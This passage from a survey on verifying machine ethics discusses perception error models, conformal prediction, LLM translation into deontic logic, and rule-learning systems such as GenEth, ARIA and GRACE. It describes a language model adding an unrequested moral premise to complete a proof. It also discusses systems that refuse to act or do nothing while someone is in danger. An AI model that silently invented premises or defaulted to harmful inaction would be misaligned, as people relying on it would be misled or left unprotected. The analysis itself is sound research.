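*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studied an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right.

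The team did not try to describe the camera or the network mathematically. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it gave each answer for each true state. These are the counts for heading:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 67.5% |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 95.7% |
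| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

Dividing each count by its row total gives

α(s, ŝ) = C(s, ŝ) / Σ C(s, ·),

the estimated probability that the network reports ŝ when the true state is s. An aircraft heading right, for example, appears to be heading straight with probability 744/1,972, or 0.377. These probabilities replace the camera and the network in a *Markov chain*, a model that gives each state fixed probabilities of moving to other states. A probabilistic model checker then calculates how likely the aircraft is to stray more than eight metres from the centre line, or to turn by more than 35 degrees. One such calculation over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. The size of the network makes no difference, because only its answers enter the model.

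Engineers could treat the smart home in the same way. They would count how often the classifier gives each answer on recorded fires and on harmless smoke, then replace the arbitrary percepts in Juno's search with the resulting probabilities. The property would then concern actual fires, whereas Juno's proof concerned only beliefs about them. It might be "in a fire, the home attempts an evacuation within five cycles with probability at least 0.98", with the exact figure depending on the counts.

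The result is only as reliable as the counts, though. None of the 2,101 left-heading images was classified as "right", but the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.14% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculated confidence intervals for the final result. This was much slower, and they could not get beyond four steps within two hours. They also left out transitions that never occurred in the data, which could be a serious omission for a rare event such as a house fire. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) replace single probabilities with intervals constructed so that the model is provably conservative. They tested the method on automatic braking in a driving simulator with YOLO11, a widely used object detector.

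Calinescu and colleagues use the error rates to design the controller as well as to check it. In one of their two cases, a robot must decide at each waypoint whether to wait for another moving machine or carry on, and must have at least a 0.9 probability of finishing its journey without a collision. A network predicts collisions, and a quick check tests whether its confidence is at least 0.8. Of 49,000 test inputs, 28,843 passed the check. When the robot was not on a collision course, the network was right for 95% of the inputs that passed and only 50% of those that failed. The controller can therefore respond differently to a prediction of "no collision" depending on whether the input passed. A home could similarly ring the residents' phones when the classifier reports no fire with low confidence.

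For comparison, Calinescu and colleagues also designed controllers by assuming that the network was always right. The robot controllers designed this way did not perform in practice as the model predicted. In the second case, a car alerts an inattentive driver, with limits on the risk and the nuisance over a 45-minute trip. None of the car controllers designed this way met both limits.

They also prove that anything a controller can achieve with imperfect perception, some controller can achieve with perfect perception, but not the other way round. A proof like Juno's therefore remains useful after a classifier replaces the hand-supplied facts. If an agent with perfect information cannot meet a requirement, no improvement to the classifier will help, and engineers can learn this before collecting any data.

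### Predicting a set of contexts

With conformal prediction, a classifier returns a set of possible contexts, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the true one. The usual procedure is short:

1. Take n labelled situations that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a score, equal to 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to the true context.
3. Sort the scores and let q be the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, where α is the error rate the designer will accept.
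4. In a new situation x, form the set Γ(x) of all contexts whose score is at most q.

The guarantee is

Pr( true context ∈ Γ(x) ) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee requires the old and new situations to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The new situation's score is then equally likely to fall anywhere among the n + 1 scores, which gives the bound. The bound holds even if the classifier is inaccurate, but a poor classifier produces larger sets.

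Suppose a verified reasoner lets the home act only if the action is permissible in every context in Γ(x). If Γ(x) contains the true context, any action the home takes is permissible. The probability of acting impermissibly is therefore at most α, provided that the ethical encoding for each context is correct.

There may be no action that is permissible in every situation in the set. If the set is {evening, night}, a utilitarian reasoner permits only leaving the lights on in the evening and only switching them off at night. No action is permissible in both, so Juno falls back on "do nothing", which leaves the lights on and wastes some electricity. If the set is {fire, burnt toast}, evacuation is the only permissible action in a fire, but its small penalty makes it impermissible for burnt toast. The home again does nothing, and people may die. The bound of α does not cover this failure because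 it applies only to actions the reasoner has evaluated, and Juno never evaluates "do nothing".

Reducing α makes this problem worse, because a stricter guarantee needs larger sets, and larger sets have fewer permissible actions in common. Reasoners that only veto actions, like the Kantian one, leave more options open and run into the problem less often. The designer could also have the home choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Wrongly leaving the lights on has a loss of 1 and wrongly switching them off a loss of 9, so the home leaves them on. An unnecessary evacuation has a loss of 1 and a missed fire a loss of 50, so the home evacuates everyone. Both choices are sensible, but the guarantee now limits only the loss, so the chosen action may not be permissible.

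*Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) applies conformal prediction to a car that controls its speed using uncertain perception. Keeping a longer distance is usually safe for every estimate in the prediction set, so the car normally has a cautious option. Ethical contexts have no option that is cautious in every case. For example, if a system can't tell whether smoke comes from a fire or from burnt toast, the cautious response to a fire would be intrusive if it were only toast.

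The guarantee is also an average over all situations. If one occasion in 10,000 involves a fire, a method that left "fire" out of every set could still be right 99.99% of the time. Calibrating on fires separately fixes this, but for α = 2% it takes at least 49 recorded fires comparable to those the home will face. With fewer, "fire" has to go into every set, and the home again has no action that suits all the possibilities.

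### Verifying the network itself

The most direct approach is to prove something about the network's answers for all inputs of a certain kind. A common target is *local robustness*. A classifier f is robust at an input x if

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x′),

so that no change smaller than ε alters its answer. This property concerns stability, not truth, and a network that confidently takes every kitchen fire for a sunset satisfies it.

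Scale is also an obstacle. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) observe that network verification generally works only for networks of modest size, and that realistic sensors are hard to model. Calinescu and colleagues add that these techniques cannot establish properties of the whole system on their own. They therefore use local robustness alongside confidence as a second run-time test, reasoning that stable answers are more often correct. Running both tests took up to about 110 milliseconds on a laptop.

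Even with faster tools, an engineer who wants to prove that a network recognises a fact has to state which inputs the fact covers. This is feasible for a simple smoke sensor, where "smoke" can mean a particle concentration above some level. Nobody has an equivalent definition of "manipulative" for strings of words. Similarity in wording can't replace one, because adding "if you love your children" to "you should see a doctor" changes few words but may turn advice into pressure, while a large rewording may change nothing of moral importance.

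Error rates and conformal sets require labelled examples rather than a definition. For manipulation, the labels are people's judgements, so a 2% error rate means that the classifier's labels differ from the annotators' 2% of the time. If the annotators overlook a subtle kind of pressure, the measured error will not include the classifier's failures to detect it.

### When conditions change or errors coincide

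Both statistical methods rely on future data resembling the test data. Watson and colleagues tested TaxiNet's heading estimates separately on bright and dark images and found accuracies of 91.25% and 53.87%, respectively. An average over both would understate its accuracy in bright light and overstate it in the dark.

They respond by building a separate error model for each condition. For a period spent in one condition, they calculate a vector b, which gives the probability of failure from each starting state, and a matrix A, which gives the probabilities of ending in each safe state. The probability of failure over two periods is then

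b₁ + A₁b₂,

meaning that the system either fails in the first period or survives it and fails in the second. Further rules bound the probability of failure for any sequence of conditions, so nobody has to predict when it will get dark. An expert does have to list the conditions and provide data for each one. This brings back some of the labour of writing contexts by hand, except that these contexts concern how well the classifier sees.

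The two kinds of context can interact. If a household camera lost as much accuracy in the dark as TaxiNet did, switching off the lights to save one unit of electricity would also make the home much worse at detecting a fire. Juno's utilities have no entry for this effect. A probabilistic model could include it if the error rates depended on whether the lights were on.

No list of conditions will be complete. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer and used in winter, when snow has changed the landscape. Their guarantee then no longer applies, so they recommend monitoring for such changes. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) responds to this limitation by generating a new controller during operation, using error estimates from an updated network. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based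 Autonomy* (2025) separates deriving a guarantee from validating it for the place of deployment. Conformal prediction has the same weakness because it assumes exchangeability, which fails when conditions change. Its prediction sets may then miss the true context more often without any outward sign.

Errors that occur together cause a different problem. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention in a footnote that, for simplicity, they modelled the errors in position and heading as independent. In a house, the same smoke could hide the flames from one classifier and the exit from another. If each classifier fails in 2% of fires, both fail in 0.04% of fires when their errors are independent, but in 2% when their errors always coincide.

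Errors can also persist over time, but in the taxiing model the error at each step is independent of earlier ones. The model also includes a run-time test that 82.1% of images pass. After a failure the system takes another picture, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. With a limit of three, the chance of aborting at any one step would be 0.179³, or about 0.6%. Glare that lasted for several seconds would spoil all three pictures, so the true figure would be higher. Assuming independence also overstates the chance that repeated checks will eventually detect something the first check missed, if the cause of the miss persists.

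Engineers can count errors jointly, as Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest, but they soon run out of data as the number of facts grows. For ten yes-or-no facts, a table of true against reported combinations has more than a million cells. Most would be empty, including many for the unusual situations that made a learned component seem attractive, such as a fire at night with a guest asleep in the study.

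### Translating text into logic

Some facts and rules reach a system as language, when a resident explains what she wants or a care plan sets out what a carer may do. A language model can translate these into formulas for a theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, tested how much the result depends on the logic the model translates into. (NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from others.)

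The choice of logic matters because different logics have different built-in rules. In the deontic logic KD, Oφ → Pφ is an axiom, so a home that ought to evacuate people is automatically permitted to do so. In ordinary first-order logic, somebody has to add that rule by hand. Farjami and colleagues compared these two with two conditional deontic logics, which can also express what an agent ought to do after violating an obligation, such as apologising for a broken promise.

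Each of their 103 test cases has a premise, a hypothesis and an explanation connecting them. In one, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. The hypothesis is that you ought to treat him, and the explanation is that a confused refusal does not express an autonomous decision. The system works in four stages:

1. A language model translates all three parts into formulas.
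2. A program checks the syntax and makes sure that the premise and explanation do not contradict each other.
3. A theorem prover tries to derive the hypothesis.
4. If it fails, the language model receives the failed step, revises the explanation and tries again, up to three times.

The best combination, GPT-4o with KD, reached a verified explanation in 80 of the 103 cases (77.67%). KD also needed the fewest revisions. First-order logic produced fewer syntax errors than the deontic logics but fewer verified explanations overall. It did best on common-sense cases, while the deontic logics did better on ethical ones. Both models tested, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, are well behind the strongest models of 2026, so the comparison between logics is probably more informative than the success rates.

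An explanation counts as verified here if the prover could derive the hypothesis from it, which does not establish that the formulas mean the same as the sentences. Suppose a resident says, "Don't evacuate us unless there's a fire." A faithful translation is ¬fire → F(evacuation attempt), which forbids evacuation when there is no fire. A model might instead write fire → O(evacuation attempt), which requires evacuation when there is a fire and permits it at any other time. Both formulas are grammatical and consistent, so a prover can derive conclusions from either. Syntax errors, which Farjami and colleagues did measure, are less worrying because the software catches them.

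The revision stage could presumably also support some wrong conclusions, because it adds premises until the conclusion follows and the consistency check rules out only contradictions. In the case of the feverish patient, the system using one of the conditional logics completed its proof by adding the premise that the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. Many doctors would agree, but this is a substantive moral principle, and the language model added it to fill a gap in the proof.

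Drechsler and Plump suggest a more cautious approach, in which a language model proposes formal properties based on policy documents, software checks them for consistency and redundancy, and human experts approve the result. The guarantees then depend on the approved formulas, not on the model's confidence. The experts would still face the problem in the example of the home that would not evacuate, where each line looked reasonable but the combination was wrong.

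### Formal Raising

Drechsler and Plump's proposal, *Formal Raising*, builds on the idea that a language model should acquire values from the start of training, as a child does, rather than have them added at the end. They want to use explicit, checkable properties in this training. Verified judgements could supply training examples, and cases the properties fail to settle could become harder lessons. So far they have implemented the reasoner as a short C program and outlined the rest.

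For each candidate action, the program receives a true-or-false entry for every property the action might violate. Each property has a priority: 100 for protecting life, 90 for avoiding serious harm, 70 for autonomy, 60 for non-manipulation, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. The program compares actions much as ETHAN compares plans, preferring the one with fewer violations at the highest priority where the two differ.

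The comparison produces exceptions that nobody has to write down. If an attacker asks where somebody is, telling the truth endangers a life (100) and lying violates truthfulness (50), so the program chooses the lie but still records it as a violation. Some properties, such as non-discrimination, are *hard*, meaning that the program rejects an action that violates one if an alternative does not. If two actions have identical violations, the program reports that the ethical model is underdetermined, so that a person can decide or add a property.

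Drechsler and Plump also sketch properties with deadlines, for example that assistance must arrive within one or two steps after the system detects a threat to life. Because the deadline runs from detection, it doesn't apply to a threat that the system misses.

The table applies these priorities to Drechsler and Plump's warning about misclassified manipulation. It shows, under different labels, whether the program chooses to put misleading emotional pressure on a user or to make an honest recommendation. It assumes that neither option has other violations.

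| Labels supplied by the classifier | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Pressure violates autonomy and non-manipulation | The program chooses the honest option, at priority 70 |
| Pressure violates non-manipulation only | The program chooses the honest option, at priority 60 |
| Neither option violates anything | Tie, reported as underdetermined |
| Pressure violates nothing, and the honest option violates privacy | The program chooses pressure, at priority 40 |

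The reasoning is correct in every row. The third row may still be unsafe even though the program reports the tie, because Drechsler and Plump allow a higher layer to settle ties by a non-ethical objective. If that objective is how often users take the advice, the higher layer will probably choose pressure. The printed C program has an entry for autonomy but none for manipulation, so it would also need extending before it could use the label.

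Mistakes about hard properties can do the most damage. In the printed program, non-discrimination is hard but protecting life is not. Suppose a home plans to help an elderly resident out of a fire first, and a classifier labels the plan as age discrimination. If the only alternative is to leave everyone inside, and the classifier doesn't label that as discrimination, the program will select it, even if the danger to life is correctly marked at priority 100.

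## Learning the rules and their priorities from cases

Drechsler and Plump chose their priorities by hand. Most people find it easier to judge a case than to state the rule behind their judgement, so several research groups collect people's verdicts on cases and have a program infer the rules. These rules are explicit, so engineers can verify them like hand-written ones. However, this verification cannot prove that the program inferred the rules people had in mind, since many different rules fit the same verdicts.

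### Learning a principle from ethicists

GenEth is a program that works out ethical principles through a dialogue with ethicists. It uses *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning which searches for logical rules that accept every positive example and reject every negative one. Anderson and Anderson (2014) explain the program using the example of a car that can take control from its driver.

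An ethicist first scores each action on each relevant duty, with positive numbers for satisfying the duty and negative numbers for violating it. The car has five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The ethicist scores taking control as (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving the driver in control as (1, −1, 1, 0, 0), and prefers the latter. GenEth subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one and stores the result, (0, 0, 2, 0, 0).

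| Case | Ethicist's verdict | Difference (collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver changes lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in control | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4. Driver brakes for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
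| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6. Driver fails to brake for a person ahead | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

A principle consists of one or more clauses, each of which sets minimum values for these differences. GenEth learns it as follows:

1. For each verdict, create a mirror image by swapping the two actions. The principle must reject every mirror image.
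2. Start with a single clause whose minimums are so low that it accepts everything.
3. Raise the minimums until the clause rejects all the mirror images.
4. If the clause now also rejects some of the real verdicts, add another clause and raise its minimums in the same way. Continue until the clauses together accept every verdict.

With only the first case, GenEth arrives at Δautonomy ≥ −1, where Δ is the difference between the two actions on that duty. This rejects the second case, in which taking control reduces autonomy by 2. GenEth therefore starts again and finds a principle with two clauses: either Δlane ≥ 1, or Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1. The third case already fits, so it changes nothing. After all six cases, the car should prefer an action if at least one of these clauses is true:

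- Δlane ≥ 1
- Δcollision ≥ 1
- Δharm ≥ 1
- Δspeed ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ −1
- Δlane ≥ −1, Δautonomy ≥ −1, Δspeed ≥ −1 and Δharm ≥ −1

Here "collision" and "harm" stand for preventing collisions and harm, so higher numbers are always better. The fourth clause lets the car stop a driver from speeding, unless the speeding may be saving a life.

An engineer can trace each clause to the cases it was learned from, and the car could cite those cases to justify an action. The Andersons chose this method partly because they had proved that giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the results cannot capture how duties interact.

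To evaluate GenEth, five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about assisted driving, search and rescue, medication reminders, and whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers (88%), and the majority never disagreed with it. However, 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and one ethicist, who worked on the project, agreed with the program every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112 (85%). Only about eleven questions concerned new cases, which test whether the program has learned a principle or just stored its examples.

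### Extracting exceptions from past decisions

GenEth needs an ethicist to score every case, whereas the ARIA algorithm (Argumentative Rule Induction A-star) works from records of past decisions. Benoît Alcaraz developed ARIA for his doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, to find the facts that make a norm inapplicable and the further facts that make it apply again.

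ARIA represents these facts as arguments that can attack each other. For example, a smart home might have a norm of keeping quiet at night. The argument "there is smoke" attacks "keep quiet", because smoke is an exception to the norm. "Somebody is making toast" attacks "there is smoke", which removes the exception. To reach a verdict, the program accepts all arguments that have no attackers, rejects the ones they attack, and repeats this with the arguments that remain. The home therefore sounds an alarm if there is smoke, but keeps quiet if somebody is also making toast.

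The algorithm builds such a graph in four steps:

1. It creates an argument for each possible value of each attribute, such as "kids = more", and a *target* argument for the decision it is trying to predict. It also creates an argument called λ, which can attack only the target. A fact that attacks λ therefore supports the decision.
2. It starts with a graph containing only the target and adds attacks one at a time.
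3. It scores each graph by its number of wrong predictions plus a small penalty for each attack, so that it prefers the simpler of two equally accurate graphs.
4. For a new situation, it deletes the arguments whose facts do not hold and checks whether the program accepts the target.

Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine, a standard classifier whose decisions are hard to explain. Each method trained on 70% of the data and predicted the remaining 30%. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

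| Dataset | Support vector machine | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional voting | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| Breast cancer | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| Heart disease | 57.8% | 79.3% |
| Iris flowers | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| Wine | 99.1% | 91.7% |
| Thyroid disease | 93.5% | 94.3% |
| Average | 89.5% | 91.5% |

ARIA has the higher average only because the support vector machine did so badly on the heart disease dataset. On the other five datasets, ARIA averages 93.9% and the support vector machine 95.9%. A loss of two percentage points seems reasonable in return for a model that people can read, but none of these datasets is about ethics.

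For an ethical test, Alcaraz used 200 cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide who should survive an accident involving an autonomous car. ARIA and a variant that also lets arguments support each other both reached 98.4%. The thesis gives no figure for the support vector machine. The cases have five attributes with three values each, so only 3⁵ = 243 situations are possible, and many test cases may have repeated ones from the training data.

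The two graphs are equally accurate but differ in an important way. In one scenario, the car can save either two people who were crossing legally or five who were crossing illegally. Under both graphs, it saves the two. In the standard graph, this result depends partly on both groups having the same number of children, whereas in the variant nothing can outweigh the fact that the two were crossing legally. The graphs could therefore lead a car to treat children differently, but the test data gave no reason to prefer either one.

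### Weighing reasons and following precedents

Many philosophers think that whether an action is required, forbidden or merely permissible depends on the weights of the reasons for and against it. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) turns this idea into a learning method. The method represents the reasons in a weighted argumentation graph, estimates their weights from cases whose status is already settled, and applies those weights to new cases. It estimates the weights with a metaheuristic, a general-purpose search that keeps improving its candidate solutions but may never find the best one.

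A simplified version, in which weights just add up, shows what the cases leave open. Suppose the residents want the home to wake everyone if there is smoke, even when a child is asleep. They give the same verdict when there is smoke and a guest has asked not to be disturbed. If s, c and g are the weights of the smoke, the sleeping child and the guest's request, these verdicts require

s > c and s > g.

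One night there is smoke, the child is asleep, and the guest has asked not to be disturbed. The home must compare s with c + g. If c and g are both 2, it wakes everyone when s is 5 but stays quiet when s is 3. Both sets of weights fit everything the residents said.

Weights in an argumentation graph do not have to be combined by addition, so the Andersons' proof about fixed weights may not apply to this method. In a doctoral thesis on the same framework, Streit develops a *holist* account of reasons, in which a fact can count differently depending on which other facts hold. For instance, smoke is usually a reason to wake people, but it may not be one when somebody is making toast.

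Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty proposed a more cautious method in their 2022 paper *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning*. Canavotto later presented it at the University of Maryland (2023) as a hybrid approach to acquiring and representing norms. It follows the way courts in common-law countries build up law through precedents. A person who decides a case on the basis of reasons W, despite opposing reasons V, establishes the priority W > V. This priority carries over to other cases by the rule

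if W > V, then W′ > V′ whenever W ⊆ W′ and V′ ⊆ V.

The side that won an earlier case must win a new case if it has at least the same reasons in its favour and the other side has no new reasons. Later decisions may add priorities but must not contradict existing ones.

In the smoke example, the residents' verdicts establish {smoke} > {child asleep} and {smoke} > {guest's request}. Neither verdict settles what to do when both the child is asleep and the guest has asked not to be disturbed, so either decision is allowed. The method of weights would give an answer without showing that the residents had never decided the case. With precedents, the home can detect that the case is open and prompt the residents for a verdict. If they say that it should wake everyone, they establish a new priority that covers both earlier verdicts.

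Horty is now working with Agata Ciabattoni and Cristinel Mateis on AXAIS, a project to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that AI systems can use. They also plan to derive complex norms from simple decisions. In its description of the project, the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF) calls acquiring norms a central open problem.

### GRACE: rules corrected by feedback

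A learned set of rules also needs a place in a working system. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, object to training a single policy both to pursue a goal and to respect moral limits. Nobody can then inspect, test or challenge the moral part separately. Their architecture, GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment), divides the work between three modules and an outside authority:

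- The *Moral Module* identifies the morally relevant facts, applies its rules to them, and outputs the permitted types of action, such as "report the risk of harm".
- The *Decision-Making Module* contains the original AI agent, which can be of almost any design. It picks a specific action that serves its goal, such as calling a particular number.
- The *Guard* checks whether the specific action belongs to a permitted type and blocks it if not, much like a shield in reinforcement learning.
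- The *Moral Advisor* is a person, a committee or another authority that comments on the agent's behaviour. Its feedback has the form (a, φ, P), meaning that the agent should have done something of type φ instead of action a, for reason P.

The Moral Module uses Horty's form of default rules. A *reason theory* ⟨R, D, <⟩ contains the kinds of fact that can be reasons (R), default rules linking those facts to types of action (D), and priorities between the rules (<). In each situation, the module finds every rule whose fact holds. If two of these rules require incompatible actions, the higher-priority rule defeats the other. If neither has priority, the module permits either action.

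Jahn and colleagues demonstrate GRACE on a hypothetical therapy assistant based on a language model, and stress that they are not recommending such assistants. It starts with two rules:

- δ₁: if information is private, protect it.
- δ₂: if the patient expresses a wish, follow it.

The second rule has priority, written δ₁ < δ₂, so a patient can ask the assistant to share private information.

A patient then writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so δ₁ applies, and he has expressed no wish, so δ₂ does not. The only permitted type of action is protecting his location, so the assistant cannot send help. It does nothing, and the Guard allows this because it discloses no private information. As with Juno's "do nothing", inaction can comply with the rules while leaving someone in danger.

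The Moral Advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The Moral Module finds that it has no such rule, so the fault lies in its own theory and not in the other modules. It adds

- δ₃: if harm is foreseeable, report it,

and ranks the new rule above every rule that applied in the criticised case. Here that means only δ₁.

Another message has the same content but adds "please do not intervene". All three rules now apply. Reporting the risk requires disclosing the patient's location, but δ₃ defeats δ₁, so privacy no longer prevents this. Reporting also goes against the patient's wish, and neither δ₂ nor δ₃ has priority over the other.

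| Message | Rules that apply | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to self-harm, before the feedback | δ₁ | Protect the location |
| Plan to self-harm, after the feedback | δ₁, δ₃ | Report the risk |
| Plan to self-harm and a wish for no intervention | δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ | Report the risk or follow the wish |

In the last case, the Decision-Making Module chooses. It may estimate how likely the patient is to hurt himself and whether an intervention would succeed. A neural network might make these estimates better than a short list of rules would. The module may also consider its goal of providing good therapy. If it decides to report the risk by phone, the Guard can still block a call to a number that does not belong to an emergency service.

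### What GRACE guarantees about the patient

If the Moral Module recognises the facts correctly and the Guard works, the assistant reports every foreseeable plan to self-harm from patients who express no wish. When a patient asks it not to intervene, the guarantee is much weaker:

□( B(harm foreseeable) ∧ B(wish for no intervention) → report ∨ no intervention ).

An assistant would satisfy this formula whether it always or never called for help in such cases. The formula excludes only other kinds of intervention, such as phoning the patient's employer. The formal layer therefore limits the assistant to two options but does not guarantee which one it takes, and that choice may determine whether the patient lives.

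Jahn and colleagues intend the learned module to handle such conflicts, and the Moral Advisor could still settle this one by adding a priority. But the learned module was designed to pursue a goal, and the architecture was meant to separate goals from moral reasoning. To preserve that separation, a designer could have the assistant refer unresolved conflicts to a human, if one is available in time.

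The order in which cases arrive can also change the reason theory that GRACE learns, even from the same advisor with the same values. Suppose the first message the advisor criticised had included the wish for no intervention. Both original rules would have applied, so the Moral Module would have ranked the new rule above both. The assistant would then have had to report the risk despite the patient's wish.

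That theory might be too broad. The advisor judged one serious case, but the theory doesn't distinguish serious harm from minor harm, so it would rank reporting above the patient's wishes for every foreseeable harm, even a hangover from drinks he plans to have. Whether this causes trouble depends on how the assistant recognises "foreseeable harm", which is again the problem of grounding.

### A robot on a bridge

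Jahn and colleagues mention proof-of-concept implementations for language models and reinforcement learning, and are working on a complete implementation. Lisa Dargasz's 2025 master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a reinforcement-learning version. In it, a simulated robot must cross a narrow bridge to deliver a package. The robot can knock people off the bridge by colliding with them, and anyone who falls into the water soon drowns unless the robot rescues them.

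At first, the robot may have no rule about what to do when someone is drowning, and continue with its delivery. A moral judge then tells the robot that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds a default rule linking a person in the water to a duty to rescue them. It can learn priorities between rules in the same way. The duty to rescue and the ban on pushing people require different techniques. A shield can enforce the ban because it only has to block certain movements. A rescue requires a sequence of actions, so Dargasz trains a neural network to carry it out.

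In initial tests, the robot learned its rules from feedback and acted on the duties it derived from them. However, the moral judge that gave the feedback was a rule-based program, so the tests show that the robot can recover rules somebody has already written down. This is easier than learning from people who cannot state their rules.

Dargasz also considers a robot that learns to rank rescuing people above not pushing them. It might then push somebody off the bridge to reach a person who is drowning, which she thinks would arguably be sound moral reasoning. Many people would strongly disagree. She discusses as a problem that the approach neglects consequences and their probabilities, and suggests that future work base priorities on expected outcomes.

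### What fifty cases leave open

Suppose ten yes-or-no features, such as "smoke", "night" and "guest staying", describe each situation in a home. As with ten guards in Juno, this gives 1,024 possible situations. If the residents judge 50 of them, 974 remain open. If each verdict is either "act" or "do not act", there are 2⁹⁷⁴ ways to fill in the rest, all consistent with the residents' judgements.

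The program must make assumptions to choose between them. Anderson, Anderson and Armen report that MedEthEx, an earlier system for medical dilemmas, needed only four training cases to find a principle that covered all 18 combinations of three duties. The assumptions built into the learning method settled the other 14. These assumptions may well be good, but the four cases cannot show that they are.

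The rule for extending precedents also assumes that adding a reason to one side never weakens that side. Suppose five of the ten features always favour acting and five always oppose it, and the residents decide to act because of the smoke, despite three opposing reasons. The same verdict then holds for any combination of the other four favourable features and any subset of the three opposing ones, so a single case decides 2⁴ × 2³ = 128 situations. A holist would object that the presence of a toaster can stop smoke from being a reason at all, in which case some of those 128 verdicts may be wrong.

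| Method | How it treats a case that nobody has judged |
|---|---|
| GenEth | Keeps its clauses as general as the existing verdicts allow |
| ARIA | Uses the graph with the fewest errors and, among equally accurate graphs, the fewest attacks |
| Weights of reasons | Applies the estimated weights |
| Precedents | Extends earlier priorities where possible and otherwise leaves the case open |
| GRACE | Applies its rules and priorities and lets the learned module choose if they conflict |

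### What engineers can check after learning

Explicit rules make some mistakes easy to find. Engineers can check whether the rules reproduce every verdict in the training data, whether the priorities contain cycles, and whether a stated property holds in every situation. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible situations, which a computer can check in an instant.

GenEth's driving principle shows how useful this can be. After the six cases, scores range from −2 to 2 for three of the duties and from −1 to 1 for the other two, which allows 9 × 9 × 9 × 5 × 5 = 18,225 comparisons between actions. In 12,995 of them (71%), each action is preferable to the other under the principle as printed, which GenEth treats as a tie.

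One of these ties concerns a driver who swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian. If taking control would keep the car in its lane and hit the pedestrian, it scores 2 higher than leaving the driver in control on staying in lane, but 2 lower on both autonomy and preventing harm. The first clause of the principle supports taking control, because it requires only an improvement in staying in lane. The third clause supports leaving the driver in control, because that prevents harm. The principle therefore gives the car no reason to prefer either avoiding the pedestrian or steering back towards them.

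The principle also fails a basic requirement for ranking actions. Consider three actions that differ only in these two scores:

| Action | Staying in lane | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

Under this principle, A and B are equal, and so are B and C, but C is better than A. The Andersons intended such principles to sort actions consistently from best to worst, which this one can't do.

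They acknowledge that so few cases can't cover everything a driving system might face, and that more cases would probably refine the principle. GenEth can also suggest what kind of case to add next. A check of the learned rules could help choose cases by finding ties for the ethicists to judge, starting with those that involve danger to people.

No such check can establish that the rules generalise correctly. That would require the right verdicts for cases nobody has judged, and the designers are learning rules because they lack those verdicts. Suppose a smart home can turn on a bedroom camera. The residents approve of this when there is smoke and no guest, and disapprove when there is a guest and no smoke. The rules "turn it on if there is smoke" and "turn it on if there is no guest" both fit these judgements, but they give opposite verdicts when a guest is asleep in a smoky room. Each rule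 is consistent, and a model checker could prove that the home follows whichever one it has learned.

An engineer could rule out the second by requiring the property □( B(smoke) → camera on ). But this property is itself an ethical rule, so this helps only where people already know what they want. For the remaining cases, engineers can estimate an error rate by setting aside some verdicts and measuring how often the rules predict them. Like the error rate of a fire detector, this estimate depends on representative data.

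### Judges who disagree or share a bias

The methods also differ in how they handle contradictory verdicts. If two cases in GenEth have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicists then have to change a verdict, add a duty that distinguishes the cases, or use a finer scale. The Andersons think that this reveals exactly what the ethicists disagree about, and that machines should not make decisions where the disagreement is genuine. Refusing to decide works better in planning than in emergencies, where the refusal has consequences of its own. Letting ethicists add duties or refine the scale also allows them to protect a careless verdict by inventing a distinction that fits it.

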